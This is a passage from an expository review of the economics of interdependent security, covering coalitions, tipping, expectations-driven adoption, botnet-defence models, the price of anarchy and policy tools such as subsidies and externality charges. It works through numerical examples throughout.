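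Airline 3 might not need a regulator. Its expected cost is 352 if nobody screens but only 200 if it screens and the others follow, so it would willingly go first if it foresaw their response. Kunreuther and Heal assume that an agent deciding whether to join a coalition expects nobody else to change. This is reasonable for one owner among millions, but less convincing for three airlines that can watch one another. The other two also have a strong reason to persuade airline 3 to screen, since each one's expected cost would fall from 433 to 85.

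#### Who belongs in the coalition

Kunreuther and Heal rank agents by how much danger each poses to the others when nobody has invested, and conclude that the minimum critical coalition consists of the agents at the top of this ranking. Each member that invests removes some of the danger and so raises the thresholds of the agents outside the coalition. The coalition is large enough when every outside agent's threshold has reached that agent's cost of investing.

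The proof considers only coalitions taken from the top of the list. Suppose an agent poses little danger to others but has such high costs that it would invest only after everyone else had. Any coalition without this agent must include all the others, so the smallest coalition may include this agent despite its low rank. The ranking is therefore a better guide when agents have similar costs.

This difficulty matters less if agents can respond in turn. In *tipping*, as Kunreuther and Heal use the word, the coalition's investment is enough to make all the other agents invest. In *cascading*, it leads one agent to invest, whose investment leads another to do so, and so on. Suppose airline 2's cost is 95 instead of 85. When airline 3 starts screening, the thresholds of the other two rise to 90, so only airline 1 invests. That raises airline 2's threshold to 100, and airline 2 then invests too.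 (The paper gives the opposite order, but its numbers imply this one.) Airline 3 is no longer a critical coalition under the strict definition, but its decision still leads both other airlines to invest.

#### Why the coalition needs large agents

No single agent in a pure mean-field model can do what airline 3 does, because each is too small to affect anyone else's risk. A critical coalition must therefore be as large as the critical mass, which at a price of 60 is 26% of the population, or 260,000 agents out of a million. If all the agents are identical, a regulator has no influential member to approach.

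A large agent can tip the rest of the population by adopting the technology. Suppose one company owns 20% of the machines in the example and protects them all. This raises the threshold cost for everyone else from 50 to 57. At a price of 55, the others would therefore adopt too, though they would otherwise stay unprotected. At a price of 80, the company would still gain by protecting its own machines, but nobody else would adopt.

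Cascades can occur without large agents. In the earlier variant where half the agents would lose 500 and half would lose 1,500, a price of 34 starts a cascade. The agents with more to lose buy first, which raises the value of protection for the others from 25 to 35, so they buy as well. This cascade is triggered by the differences between agents rather than by the size of one agent, as with airline 3 in the other example.

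### When agents look ahead

Agents may also act on what they expect others to do later. *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2023) studies this using SINPE Móvil, a payment app that Costa Rica's central bank launched in May 2015. By 2021, more than 60% of the country's adults used it. The app is not a security product, but it is worth more to each user when more people have it, so adoption decisions are complements.

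In the model, a person who has the app receives a benefit of b(θ₀ + θ₁x) at each moment, where x is the adoption share and θ₀ and θ₁ are constants. The variable b measures how useful the app is to that person, and it changes at random over time. Getting the app has a one-off cost, and each person chooses when to pay it.

The mean-field equilibrium is now a path of adoption over time instead of a single share. People expect a certain path, and each adopts once b rises above a cut-off that depends on that path. In equilibrium, their decisions produce the path they expected.

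Several such paths may begin from the same state, in which case the starting point does not determine what happens. For a version of the model with a finite number of periods, Alvarez and colleagues prove that there is a highest path and a lowest one, and that every other equilibrium path lies between them. They find the highest by starting their calculation from the belief that everyone adopts at once, and the lowest by starting from the belief that nobody ever does. If the initial number of users is below a critical mass, one equilibrium is that nobody adopts from then on, but there may be others.

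#### When expectations alone can start the move

The example shows how much effect expectations can have. Suppose nobody has protection, which costs 60 a year, and each agent can change its decision only when its contract is renewed. Renewals happen at random, every five years on average.

If an agent expects nobody else to buy protection, it values protection at 50 a year and declines. If it instead expects every other agent to buy at renewal, protection is still worth 50 a year to it at first, but the value rises towards 100 as the others buy. Ignoring interest, the average over the contract is about 72 a year, so the agent buys. Agents that renew later have even more reason to buy, so they buy too, and the expectation proves correct.

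Expectations alone can therefore start the move at any price below about 72. With interest at 5% a year, the early years count for more and the limit falls to about 69. At a price of 80, the first buyers would lose money even if everyone followed them. Optimistic agents could still push adoption higher once 33% of the population had protection, while myopic agents need 68%.

Pessimism can also move a population to another equilibrium. Suppose the price is 80 and everyone has protection, but each agent expects all the others to drop it at renewal. Protection is then worth an average of only 72 over the next contract, so every agent drops it, and adoption collapses even though neither the price nor the product has changed. This cannot happen at a price of 60, because protection would still be worth more than its price.

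The limit of 72 is the average of the threshold cost over all adoption shares, which is the same boundary that Dong and Wu's method gives. If every contract came up for renewal on the same day, no agent would have to go first, and expectations could start the move at any price below 100. The price therefore doesn't have to be nearly as low when agents can coordinate their timing.

#### When waiting delays the move

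When contracts come up at random, some agents have to decide early, but agents that can choose when to decide may prefer to wait. Suppose protection costs 1,200 once and lasts forever, which at 5% interest is equivalent to 60 a year. While nobody else has it, an agent that waits another year saves 60 in interest and gives up protection worth 50. The agent is better off waiting even if it is certain that the others will buy eventually, and if all agents reason this way, no one buys.

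Alvarez and colleagues find the same all-or-nothing behaviour when each person's b is constant. From an ordinary starting point, adoption either jumps at once to its final level or does not change. When b varies at random, some people find the app useful enough to get it early while others wait, so adoption is gradual.

Data from Costa Rica partly support this account. About three-quarters of transactions in 2018 were between neighbours, co-workers or relatives, and the app spread gradually within these groups. Early adopters used it more and had higher wages. But to match the slow start, Alvarez and colleagues added a process in which people hear about the app at random. Waiting for others therefore seems to explain only part of the delay.

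The cost of adoption is fixed in the model, but buyers of a new technology often expect its price to fall. Suppose permanent protection in the example costs 900, equivalent to 45 a year. A sole buyer would gain 5 a year by buying now. If it expects the price to drop by more than 5 over the next year, it gains more by waiting.

If the price falls by 20 a year, the first purchase is not worth making until the price reaches 600, which takes 15 years. At that point, waiting another year would save 30 in interest and 20 on the price, exactly the value of a year's protection to a sole buyer. A falling price can thus keep a population unprotected long after it is low enough that agents would start buying if they expected it to fall no further. If each agent expected all the others to buy immediately, however, protection would be worth 100 a year and nobody would wait.

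### A temporary push

A temporary price cut can have lasting effects because of hysteresis, but it works by favouring the new technology. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) proposes an intervention that treats the old and new technologies alike. The title refers to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how small, gradual changes cause sudden jumps.

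In the basic model, users of each technology receive a payoff equal to the share of the population that uses it, but users of the old technology also incur an extra cost γ. The new technology becomes more attractive once its share exceeds (1 − γ)/2, which is always less than half.

Agents usually choose the option that has performed better but sometimes try the other. A parameter T, called the temperature, sets how often they do this. At T = 0 they always choose the better-performing option, and at a very high T they choose almost at random.

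Suppose everyone starts with the old technology and T rises slowly. As more agents experiment, the old technology's share gradually falls. In one illustration, it reaches 69% before the old equilibrium merges with the unstable one and both disappear. The share then drops to 15%. When T returns to zero, everyone adopts the new technology because it is already past its critical mass.

An authority cannot directly set T, agents' willingness to experiment. Leonardos and colleagues suggest temporarily taxing the income from both technologies at the same rate. This shrinks the difference in payoff between the two, so agents have less reason to stick to the better-paying one. In their model, cutting all payoffs by a given factor has the same effect on choices as raising T by that factor.

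In the security example at a price of 60, a sole buyer loses 10 a year. If agents experiment just enough that 3% of them would buy despite that loss, their purchases reduce contamination. Buyers then lose less, so more agents buy, and adoption rises to about 9%. With slightly more experimentation, adoption rises to almost 100% and stays there when the experimentation stops.

At a price of 80, the same method fails because the critical mass is 68% and adoption from a low start never passes 50%, however much agents experiment. The method could even undo full adoption if the population already had it. It works in the example only if the critical mass is below half, which requires a price below about 71. Leonardos and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the better technology always needs less than half the population.

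The method also provably works when network effects are stronger or small disturbances affect the learning process. But laboratory and field tests are left to future work, and it is uncertain whether people with less at stake would try a new product more often. For security, lowering the stakes would mean reimbursing part of both the price of protection and the losses from attacks, which would give agents less reason to be careful while the policy lasted.

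For each of these ways of leaving the status quo, the next table gives the price below which an unprotected population in the example can reach full adoption.

| What starts the move | What it requires | Price limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents react to current adoption | Buying alone must pay | 50 |
| A company with 20% of the machines protects them all | Others must react to its decision | 57 |
| Agents experiment for a time | Critical mass must be below half | 71 |
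| Agents expect everyone to buy at renewal | Agents must trust that later ones will follow | 72 |
| Agents expect everyone to buy on the same day | Agents must be able to act together | 100 |

### When infection and defence change together

In the example, contamination falls as soon as agents buy protection, but real infections take time to clear. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan (2015) include this delay in *Mean-field-game model for Botnet defense in Cyber-security*, which models a botnet, a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely.

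Each computer is either defended or undefended, and either infected or healthy. Its owner pays a fee while the defence is on and bears a loss while the computer is infected. Infection comes from the criminal's direct attacks and from other infected computers. Owners can switch the defence on or off at any time, though the change takes effect after a random delay.

Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan look for stable equilibria in which the owners' best responses keep the level of infection constant. Apart from ties, only four strategies can be best: always defend, never defend, defend only while healthy, or defend only while infected. They solve the model for owners who switch much faster than infections spread, and find the points at which the number of equilibria changes.

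Their equations show how abrupt such a change can be. Suppose an infection costs the owner 100 a month and lasts a month on average. Direct attacks infect an undefended computer at a rate of 0.1 a month. An infected computer infects 0.9 others a month when nearly all the rest are healthy. The defence stops direct attacks but not infection from other computers. It also does not speed up recovery, so owners have no reason to pay for it while infected.

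If y is the share of computers that are infected, the most a healthy owner will pay each month is

10 / (1.1 + 0.9y).

When nobody uses the defence, 24% of computers are infected and the defence is worth about 7.60. When all healthy computers have it, the infection dies out and the defence is worth about 9.10. At any fee between these values, both states are stable equilibria. Lowering the fee from 8 to 7.70 would have no effect on an undefended population, but lowering it to 7.50 would eventually eliminate the infection.

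If the defence also stopped infection from other computers, it would be worth about 24 when nobody used it and 9 when everybody did. Investments would then be substitutes, and adoption would grow gradually as the fee fell. So the distinction between partial and complete protection still matters when infection changes over time.

The delay also determines how long a temporary price cut has to last. Suppose the fee is normally 8 and the seller lowers it to 7. Owners of healthy computers switch on the defence almost immediately, but the share of infected computers takes about 21 months to fall from 24% to 1%. The seller can restore the normal fee after six weeks, when the share drops below about 17%, because the defence is then worth more than 8 and owners will keep it. If the seller ended the offer after a month, owners would switch the defence off and infection would return to 24%.

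## Whether the new equilibrium is better, and for whom

A whole population can adopt a new technology and end up worse off than before it arrived. This can happen if the technology moves attacks to other people instead of stopping them. If the technology stops attacks, the more common problem is that too few people buy it.

### Counting the cost

The usual measure of an equilibrium is its total cost, which is what all agents pay for protection plus the losses they expect to suffer. Dividing this by the number of agents gives an average cost that is easy to compare between equilibria. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost achievable. If it is 1, even the worst equilibrium is as good as any outcome a planner could arrange. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) uses this definition for agents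 who choose how much to spend. It reports values above 1, reflecting underinvestment, for several plausible relations between spending and risk.

The measure leaves out what attackers gain. If a thief takes $1,000, the measure counts a loss of $1,000, although the money still exists. Most people would leave out a thief's gains on purpose, but there is a stronger case for counting the gains from other transfers. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so much of its price may be profit for the seller rather than a cost to society. In La's model, insurance premiums and payouts do cancel out, because they only move money between customers and insurers.

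The measure also counts a $1,000 loss the same whether it falls on a bank or on a household that cannot pay its rent, and it ignores any dislike of risk. In the example with no adoption, each agent has a 55% chance of losing 1,000, which the measure counts as 550. The cautious agent described earlier, who would pay 620 to avoid a 50% chance of that loss, would pay about 665 to avoid a 55% chance.

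Finally, the measure ignores switching costs and whatever the first buyers lose before others follow.

### Partial protection: a large gain that may be out of reach

If everyone in the example has partial protection, nobody suffers a loss and each agent pays only the price. The next table compares this outcome with the worst equilibrium at several prices.

| Price | Average cost in the worst equilibrium | Lowest achievable average cost | Price of anarchy |
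|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 550 | 500 | 1.1 |
| 150 | 550 | 150 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 550 | 60 | 9.2 |
| 45 | 45 | 45 | 1 |

As the technology's price falls from 500 to 60, the price of anarchy rises from 1.1 to 9.2 because the best possible outcome improves, while an unprotected population is no worse off. The price of anarchy peaks at 11 when the technology costs just over 50, and drops to 1 below 50 because everyone buys.

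#### Why full adoption is better when both equilibria exist

Kunreuther and Heal prove that if no adoption and full adoption are both equilibria, every agent is better off with full adoption. Suppose everyone has partial protection and nobody wants to give it up. An agent that gave it up would face only its direct risk, because the others would not contaminate it. Since it prefers to keep paying, the price c must be less than its expected direct loss, pL. If nobody had protection, the same agent would face contamination as well as the direct risk, so its expected cost would be more than pL and therefore more than c.

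The argument applies to each agent separately, so prices, risks and losses may differ between agents. It also shows that no mixture of investors and non-investors is better than full adoption. An agent bears at least pL without protection and at least c with it. If c is below pL for every agent, no arrangement can bring anyone's cost below c, which is what each pays under full adoption.

The unstable equilibrium in the example fits this ranking. At a price of 80 and an adoption share of 68%, every agent has an expected cost of 280, compared with 550 under no adoption and 80 under full adoption. Leduc and Momot prove a similar result for their network model. If partial protection allows several equilibria, moving to one with more investment leaves no agent worse off, because the reduction in risk always makes up for the extra spending.

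#### The prices at which everyone would gain but nobody buys

Full adoption is better than no adoption at any price below 550, but it is an equilibrium only at prices up to 100. At a price of 150, full adoption would save each agent 400. But each could save another 50 by not buying if all the others bought, so the agents face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two airlines did at that price.

When the price falls from 500 to 150, adoption does not change. The technology now costs much less than the losses it could prevent, but the population still bears all of those losses.

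As with the two airlines, the range of prices with this problem is nine times as wide as the range in which agents only need to coordinate. In Kunreuther and Heal's formulas, this ratio is (1 − p)/p regardless of the probability of contamination. If the direct risk p were 1% instead of 10%, the ratio would be 99. So when direct risks are small, optimism and tipping can produce universal adoption at only a small fraction of the prices at which everyone would benefit from it.

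Technology that also stops contamination leads to a much better equilibrium at the same price. If complete protection costs 150, about 92% of agents buy it and everyone's expected cost is 150. Leduc and Momot prove that, other things being equal, average welfare is higher under complete protection than in even the best equilibrium under partial protection.

### Free-riding under complete protection

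With complete protection, too, fewer agents adopt than would be best for them together. At a price of 300, adoption settles at about 64%. Buyers pay 300 and the others expect to lose 300, so the average cost is 300. The average would be lowest, at about 283, if about 82% adopted. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of these two averages, is therefore only 1.06.

Adoption cannot stay at 82% because of *free-riding*, which means benefiting from other people's spending without contributing. With so many agents protected, those without protection would expect to lose only 203. Each buyer could save 97 by going without protection, and buyers would keep dropping it until adoption fell back to 64%.

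The loss is small partly because the equilibrium brings most of the available benefit. Without the technology, the average cost would be 550. Voluntary purchases reduce it by 250, and the best adoption share would reduce it by 267. If raising adoption from 64% to 82% cost each agent a one-off 100 in administration, the population would need about six years to recover the money.

Each further purchase also helps fewer people, because agents who have already bought the technology are safe. One more purchase lowers other agents' total expected losses by about 176 when 64% have adopted and by about 97 when 82% have. The latter reduction only just offsets the buyer's net loss from paying 300 to avoid an expected loss of 203.

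With only two agents, a second vaccination may not protect anyone else. Kunreuther and Heal claim that when one of two people is vaccinated, vaccinating the other would lower the total cost. But their calculation includes the risk that the unvaccinated person catches the disease from the vaccinated one, which their own payoff table rules out. With the earlier numbers and a vaccine costing 150, the total cost is 250 if one person gets vaccinated and 300 if both do. The equilibrium with one vaccination is already the best outcome, and more vaccination would help only if at least a third person benefited.

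In the large population, the gap is widest at a price of 550, where the first buyer is indifferent and the price of anarchy is about 1.2. Between 550 and about 862, nobody buys complete protection, although total cost would be lower if some agents did. Above that range, total cost is lowest when nobody buys.

Lelarge and Bolot find the same kind of inefficiency when infections spread along a network. They report that the price of anarchy for complete protection exceeds 1 when the price is above pL. Below pL, everyone buys protection, which is also the best outcome. In their network with ten neighbours per agent, where 73% of agents buy protection at a price of 500, their formulas give a lowest achievable average cost of about 423, so the price of anarchy is again about 1.2.

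### When people buy too much protection

In all these cases, one agent's protection makes the others safer. Now suppose a device only diverts attacks to other agents. Attackers carry out a fixed number of attacks a year and choose targets without the device as long as there are any. If nobody has the device, each agent expects to lose 100, and the device costs 60.

The first buyer pays 60 to avoid an expected loss of 100, but the attacks it avoids fall on everyone else. Once half the population has the device, each agent without it expects to lose 200. Everyone therefore buys. The attackers then have only device owners to choose from, so each agent again expects to lose 100, and the 60 spent on the device raises the average cost from 100 to 160. Nobody can safely give up the device, because anyone who did would attract every attack.

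This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agents buy too much instead of too little. A price cut to 30 would reduce the waste, but the average cost would still be 130, so the population would be better off without the device. Universal adoption would pay at a price of 60 only if the device prevented more than 60% of the losses rather than moving them.

#### Two equilibria with the ranking reversed

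Visible burglar alarms can produce two equilibria, and the one with more protection can be worse for every owner. Suppose the burglar on the earlier street of ten houses gives up if every house has an alarm. A burglary causes a loss of 1,000 and an alarm costs 300, so each owner expects to lose 100 in the equilibrium without alarms and pays 300 in the one with them.

Kunreuther and Heal's proof does not apply here because it assumes that other people's protection never adds to an agent's risk. The last owner is willing to pay 300 because having an alarm is better than being the sole target, so this willingness doesn't show that the street is better off with alarms.

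Kunreuther and Heal find that a coalition can more easily tip the remaining airlines into investing when investment displaces attacks onto unscreened airlines. But easier tipping helps only if the resulting equilibrium is better.

#### Attackers who choose targets in a network

In practice, protection usually diverts some attacks and stops others, and successful attacks may spread. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) combines these effects in a model of agents who hold one another's confidential information, so a break-in at one agent can expose its contacts' information. If the attacker chooses victims at random, agents spend too little on security. If the attacker looks for weak targets, agents may spend too little or too much.

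de Witte and colleagues find that agents overspend when they depend little on one another, either because they have few contacts or because they rarely pass information on. The reason is probably that diverting an attack to a stranger costs the agent nothing. Diverting it to someone who holds the agent's own secrets is much less useful, and protecting such contacts does more good.

Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, reach a similar conclusion for attackers who choose targets to do the most damage. When one agent invests more, the attack shifts to other parts of the network, which gives each agent an additional incentive to overinvest. In equilibrium, agents may therefore invest more than would be best for the whole network.

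Acemoglu and colleagues also question the usual argument that, when the attacker is not strategic, agents spend too little because they ignore the benefits to others. They call it incomplete because investments in their model are also strategic substitutes. If some agents spend too little, others have more reason to spend, and may spend more than they would at the social optimum.

Suppose a company exchanges files with ten customers and has a 10% chance of a break-in. A break-in would spread to every customer and cost the company and each customer 1,000. The customers face no other risk. Complete protection costs the company 150 and each customer 80. The company declines it, because its own expected loss is only 100. Each customer then pays 80 to avoid an expected loss of 100. The customers spend 800 in all and the company expects to lose 100, for a total of 900. If the company bought protection,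 the total would be 150 and no customer would need any, so the customers overinvest because the company underinvests.

Acemoglu and colleagues give conditions that guarantee underinvestment. The cost of extra security must rise steeply enough as an agent becomes more secure, and the network must either be symmetric, so that no agent has a special position, or look like a tree around each agent. The company and its customers do not meet the cost conditions, because each either buys a fixed product or does not, and protection costs the company much more than it costs a customer. Many theoretical models assume identical agents or tree-like networks, so their shared finding that people underinvest is weaker evidence about real networks than it may seem.

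### How large the inefficiency can be

Lelarge proves that a planner would always choose a higher adoption share than the agents reach on their own. At an equilibrium, the last agent to invest is indifferent because its benefit equals the price. But its investment also makes other agents safer, so total cost would fall if adoption rose slightly.

This seems to contradict the result that full adoption is efficient whenever it is an equilibrium. The difference comes from Lelarge's assumption that losses vary continuously from zero to some maximum. Agents with almost nothing to lose will never pay for protection, so full adoption is never an equilibrium at a positive price. The theorem also assumes that attacks strike at random, so it does not cover devices that divert them.

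Protecting agents with little to lose can greatly reduce other agents' losses. Suppose losses in the example are spread evenly from 0 to 2,000 and partial protection costs 80. As before, about 39% of agents invest, and the average cost is about 401. The average cost would fall to 80 if everyone invested. Even an agent with nothing to lose should have protection, because its computer can contaminate others. If all the other computers were already protected, protecting this one would lower other agents' expected losses by about 693 in total.

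#### Bounds for agents who choose how much to spend

Lelarge's theorem doesn't quantify the inefficiency, but he refers to other work that does, including *How bad are selfish investments in network security?* by Jiang, Anantharam and Walrand (2011). In one of their models, each user's security depends on a weighted sum of everyone's spending, and extra spending never becomes more productive as the sum grows. For each user, they calculate how much that user's spending helps every other user, relative to the same amount spent by the other user. Their upper limit on the price of anarchy is 1 plus the sum of these ratios for the user whose sum is largest.

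If ten users benefit equally from every dollar that any of them spends, the limit on the price of anarchy is 10. Suppose each user expects to lose $990, and every dollar spent by anyone saves each user 99 cents until all the losses are gone. Nobody spends anything, because a dollar saves the spender only 99 cents, and the users lose $9,900 in total. Spending $1,000 between them would have prevented all the losses, so the price of anarchy is 9.9. If a dollar spent by one user helped each of the others only a tenth as much as it helped the spender, the limit would be 1.9. Inefficiency can therefore be severe only if agents' spending greatly benefits others.

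#### Connections and cascades

La derives an upper bound on the price of anarchy in networks whose agents differ in their number of connections. The bound applies when protection costs at least as much as it would save on direct attacks alone. It equals the average number of attacks, both direct and spread from other agents, that an agent would suffer per direct attack if nobody had protection.

Suppose an infected agent attacks each neighbour with a probability of 10% and infections travel at most five steps. If every agent has 10 connections, the limit is about 5. With 20 connections each, it is about 54, because each infection then produces more than one new infection on average and the number of attacks grows at every step.

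The limit is a worst case, and a particular network may do much better. In one of La's simulations, the price of anarchy came close to the limit, but he had chosen the numbers to produce that result. His model also adds up the losses from repeated attacks, so it does not apply where a second attack does no further harm.

La also examines how likely a single infection is to spread through a large part of the network, which is called a *cascade*. Average cost can hide this danger, because a 1% chance each year that all agents fail together counts the same as 1% of agents failing every year. In the simulations, when infections could normally travel further before a countermeasure such as a patch stopped them, more agents bought protection and cascades became less likely. More agents also bought protection when each infected agent was more likely to attack its neighbours, but cascades became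 more likely because the extra protection did not fully offset the more infectious attacks.

#### How much the bounds depend on the model

*Equilibrium and Selfish Behavior in Network Contagion* (Zhang and Kapoor, 2025) studies people who choose between precautions such as wearing masks and staying at home. The paper's limit depends on R₀, the average number of people one infected person would infect in a population with no immunity. If all groups mix in a simple way, the limit equals e^R₀/R₀. For the original COVID-19 virus, with R₀ estimated at 1.4 to 2.4, the limit is between about 2.9 and 4.6.

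These values cannot be compared with the others because Zhang and Kapoor divide the highest achievable total benefit by the benefit in the worst equilibrium, instead of comparing costs. Their limit is also never below about 2.7, even for a disease that barely spreads, so it cannot show that voluntary precautions work well.

Small changes in a model can greatly change such results. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* considers several defenders who protect different targets from one attacker. In simple versions, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of defenders. In a more general version, it approaches a constant as the number of defenders grows. The proportional growth occurs only when several of the model's quantities are exactly zero, which the paper calls an atypical special case.

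### Who gains and who pays

Full adoption can lower the average cost and still leave some agents worse off. In the population with losses spread evenly from 0 to 2,000, 39% invest at a price of 80, and an agent without protection has a 41% chance of a loss. If everyone had to invest, an agent who stood to lose 1,000 would pay 80 to avoid an expected loss of 411, but one who stood to lose 100 would pay 80 to avoid an expected loss of 41. The average cost would fall from 401 to 80, but everyone with less than about 195 at stake, roughly a tenth of the population, would be worse off. The others would gain more than enough to compensate them, but nothing in the game requires them to do so.

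#### The first to pay

The first buyers often benefit least from their own purchase. When identical agents face a price of 60 for partial protection, the first buyer's expected cost rises from 550 to 560, while agents who wait become slightly safer without paying. The first buyer gains only if others also buy, and by the end every agent has an expected cost of 60.

In Kunreuther and Heal's three-airline example, the airline that invests in security first gains less than half as much as each of the other two. Those two could pay it to invest first and still be better off.

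Under complete protection, the gains from more adoption go entirely to agents who never buy. When adoption rises from 64% to 82% at a price of 300, existing buyers still pay 300, and new buyers pay 300 instead of expecting to lose 300. The expected loss of the remaining 18% falls from 300 to 203. Nobody is worse off, but new buyers would prefer to be among the 18% who do not buy.

Leduc and Momot prove that agents with more connections are never better off in equilibrium than agents with fewer, whichever kind of protection is available. Under partial protection, they are at least as likely to suffer a loss. Under complete protection, they may be safer because they buy it, but its cost leaves them no better off.

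#### Those who cannot afford protection

The models usually assume that agents buy protection whenever it is worth the price, but some agents may not have the money. Suppose partial protection costs 60 and a tenth of the population cannot afford it. The others still want it, because with 90% adoption it is worth 93 to each of them. Agents without protection then have an expected cost of about 160. Buyers have an expected cost of about 127, which is the price of 60 plus an expected loss of 67 from contamination by those who could not pay.

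There are nine buyers for every agent who cannot pay. Together, those nine lose about 600 because that agent is unprotected, and protecting the agent would cost them 60. But in a large population, no single buyer gains noticeably by paying for one more agent, so the buyers also free-ride on one another. This is an argument for a subsidy.

If only 20% of agents could afford the technology, even they would not buy it. The other 80%, unable to pay, could still contaminate them, so protection would be worth at most 57 to each of them, which is less than the price.

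#### Those who adopt late

Adoption by others can help or harm an agent without protection, depending on where the blocked attacks go. The next table gives such an agent's expected cost in the example under three assumptions about this.

| Adoption share | Blocked attacks disappear | Half move to unprotected agents | All move to unprotected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| 50% | 364 | 495 | 600 |
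| 80% | 217 | 538 | 750 |
| 90% | 160 | 693 | 1,000 |

If blocked attacks disappear, late adopters benefit from everyone who bought before them. If blocked attacks all move to other targets, the danger to those without protection grows with every purchase, and at 90% adoption each of them is certain to suffer a loss.

If half the attacks move, agents without protection at first become safer as adoption spreads, because the reduction in contamination outweighs the extra attacks. Later, the remaining attacks fall on fewer and fewer targets. Once adoption passes about 82%, agents who still lack protection are worse off than if nobody had bought it. A study of displacement that ends while adoption is low could therefore find that everyone benefits and miss the later harm to the last agents without protection, who may be the ones who cannot afford it.

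## Subsidies, mandates, insurance and certification

A government that wants people to adopt a security technology may only have to move them to a better equilibrium that already exists. In the running example, if partial protection is priced at 60 or 80, the government could do this and then stop intervening, because adoption would sustain itself.

At a price of 150, everyone would still be better off with full adoption, but it is not an equilibrium, so any subsidy, fine or rule that brings it about has to stay in place. A temporary measure also has no lasting effect if there is only one equilibrium, as when losses are spread evenly between 0 and 2,000.

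### The cost of tipping a population

Kunreuther and Heal calculate what a regulator or trade association would have to pay to tip a population out of an equilibrium in which nobody invests. Each recipient needs the difference between its cost of investing and the highest cost at which it would invest if nobody else did. In their three-airline example, this is 38 for airline 3 and 22 for each of the others. Paying all three would cost 82, but paying only airline 3 is enough, because its screening leads the others to screen too.

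The standard economic remedy, a *Pigouvian subsidy*, would pay an airline the full value of the benefit its screening brings to others. By Kunreuther and Heal's numbers, airline 3's screening would lower the other two airlines' expected losses by 486 in total, nearly thirteen times the smallest subsidy that would persuade airline 3 to screen.

Each payment is the amount a recipient needs if it expects to be the only one to change, so airline 3 would need less if it foresaw the others' response. The payments also exclude any later amounts needed to keep a recipient from switching back. If airline 3's screening cost were 201 instead of 200, it would need 39 to start and then 1 a year for as long as the regulator wanted it to continue.

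Kunreuther and Heal also state that the cheapest group to pay always has the fewest possible members. Their proof shows only that it has no unnecessary members. Suppose screening costs airlines 1 and 2 80 each and costs airline 3 199. Paying airline 3 alone costs 37. Paying the other two costs only 34, and airline 3 then screens because its threshold rises to 200. A regulator should therefore compare groups by cost as well as size.

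In a large population of identical agents, the regulator has to pay enough of them to reach the critical mass. The next table gives the cost in the example, averaged over the whole population. The last column assumes that the regulator recruits agents one at a time and pays each only what it needs to adopt at that point.

| Price | Critical mass | Payment to each recipient | Cost per head, everyone paid the same | Cost per head, paid in sequence |
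|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68% | 30 | 20 | 11 |
| 60 | 26% | 10 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 51 | 3% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

When the price falls from 80 to 60, the cost of tipping falls by 87%, because the regulator pays fewer agents and gives each of them less. A price cut can therefore make a successful policy much cheaper even if it produces no sales by itself. At a price of 60, one-time spending of 2.6 per head would lower the average yearly cost from 550 to 60.

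A subsidy that is too small may be wasted. If the price were 60 and the regulator subsidized only 20% of agents, protection would be worth 57 to each of them, so they would drop it when the subsidy ended. The regulator could instead promise to compensate buyers only if adoption stayed below the critical mass. If everyone believed the promise, everyone would buy and the regulator would pay nothing, but if few people believed it, the regulator would have to compensate them.

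### Charging agents for the harm they do

At a price of 150, a subsidy of just over 50 a year for each agent would keep everyone protected. A fine of just over 50 for going without protection would do the same and would cost the government nothing beyond enforcement. Either would have to exceed 100 when no one is protected yet, because protection is worth only 50 to an agent that buys it alone.

A more general rule is to charge each agent for the harm it does to others. La (2017), in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*, proves that such a charge can lead self-interested agents to the outcome with the lowest total cost. In his model, agents choose how much to spend on security, and spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, whether it comes directly from outside or through an infected neighbour.

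Let u be the probability that an attack on a typical neighbour succeeds, and let g(u) be the average number of attacks that arrive through each neighbour. Total losses from these indirect attacks are proportional to u · g(u), the number of attacks multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. As agents become more vulnerable, this total grows at the rate

g(u) + u · g′(u),

where g′(u) is the rate at which g rises with u. An agent that lets its own security slip bears the first term itself. The second term falls on others, so the charge should equal it. If g(u) is proportional to u^b, the charge is b times the agent's own losses from indirect attacks.

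The charge is based on an agent's own indirect losses because, in the model, these indicate how much harm the agent does to others. Agents with many neighbours and weak protection both suffer and pass on the most attacks. In practice, such a charge would give companies a reason to hide break-ins. Someone would also have to establish which losses came through a neighbour and estimate how g changes with u.

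The result requires each extra dollar of spending to reduce the chance of infection by less than the dollar before, and losses from repeated attacks to add up. It also requires g(u) + u · g′(u) to rise with u, which may not happen if the number of indirect attacks levels off as security worsens. La's game has only one equilibrium even without the charge, so his theorem does not show that charges can move a population from a worse equilibrium to a better one.

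In the running example, whether a charge on unprotected agents leads to full adoption depends on the price of protection. When nobody has protection, each unprotected agent adds about 312 to the others' expected losses. Charging each unprotected agent this amount raises the value of protection from 50 to 362, so at a price of 150 everyone buys protection and nobody pays the charge. At a price of 500, zero adoption is still an equilibrium, even though full adoption would lower the average cost from 550 to 500.

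If complete protection costs 300, charging each unprotected agent about 97 would raise adoption from 64% to the best level, 82%. A subsidy of 97 for each buyer would have the same effect, but it would cost about 80 per head of population to achieve a saving of 17 per head. If collecting the money wasted more than about a fifth of it, the subsidy would do more harm than good.

Making agents compensate those they harm would be another way to charge them. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* notes that establishing what caused a loss is costly. It also describes Varian's alternative, a standard of *due care*, which penalises an agent after an incident only if it had spent less than a set amount on security.

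### Schemes that people can refuse to join

A regulator usually does not know how much each agent would gain from better security. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap* describes a scheme in which the agents supply this information. Each agent proposes how much everyone should spend on security and the prices at which they should compensate one another. The regulator adopts the average of the spending proposals and penalises agents whose proposals disagree. In equilibrium, the proposals match the optimal spending. Each agent pays the others in proportion to how much it benefits from their security, and the payments sum to zero.

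This works only if everyone takes part. The paper assumes that the regulator secures participation separately, for example by making it a condition of doing business with the government.

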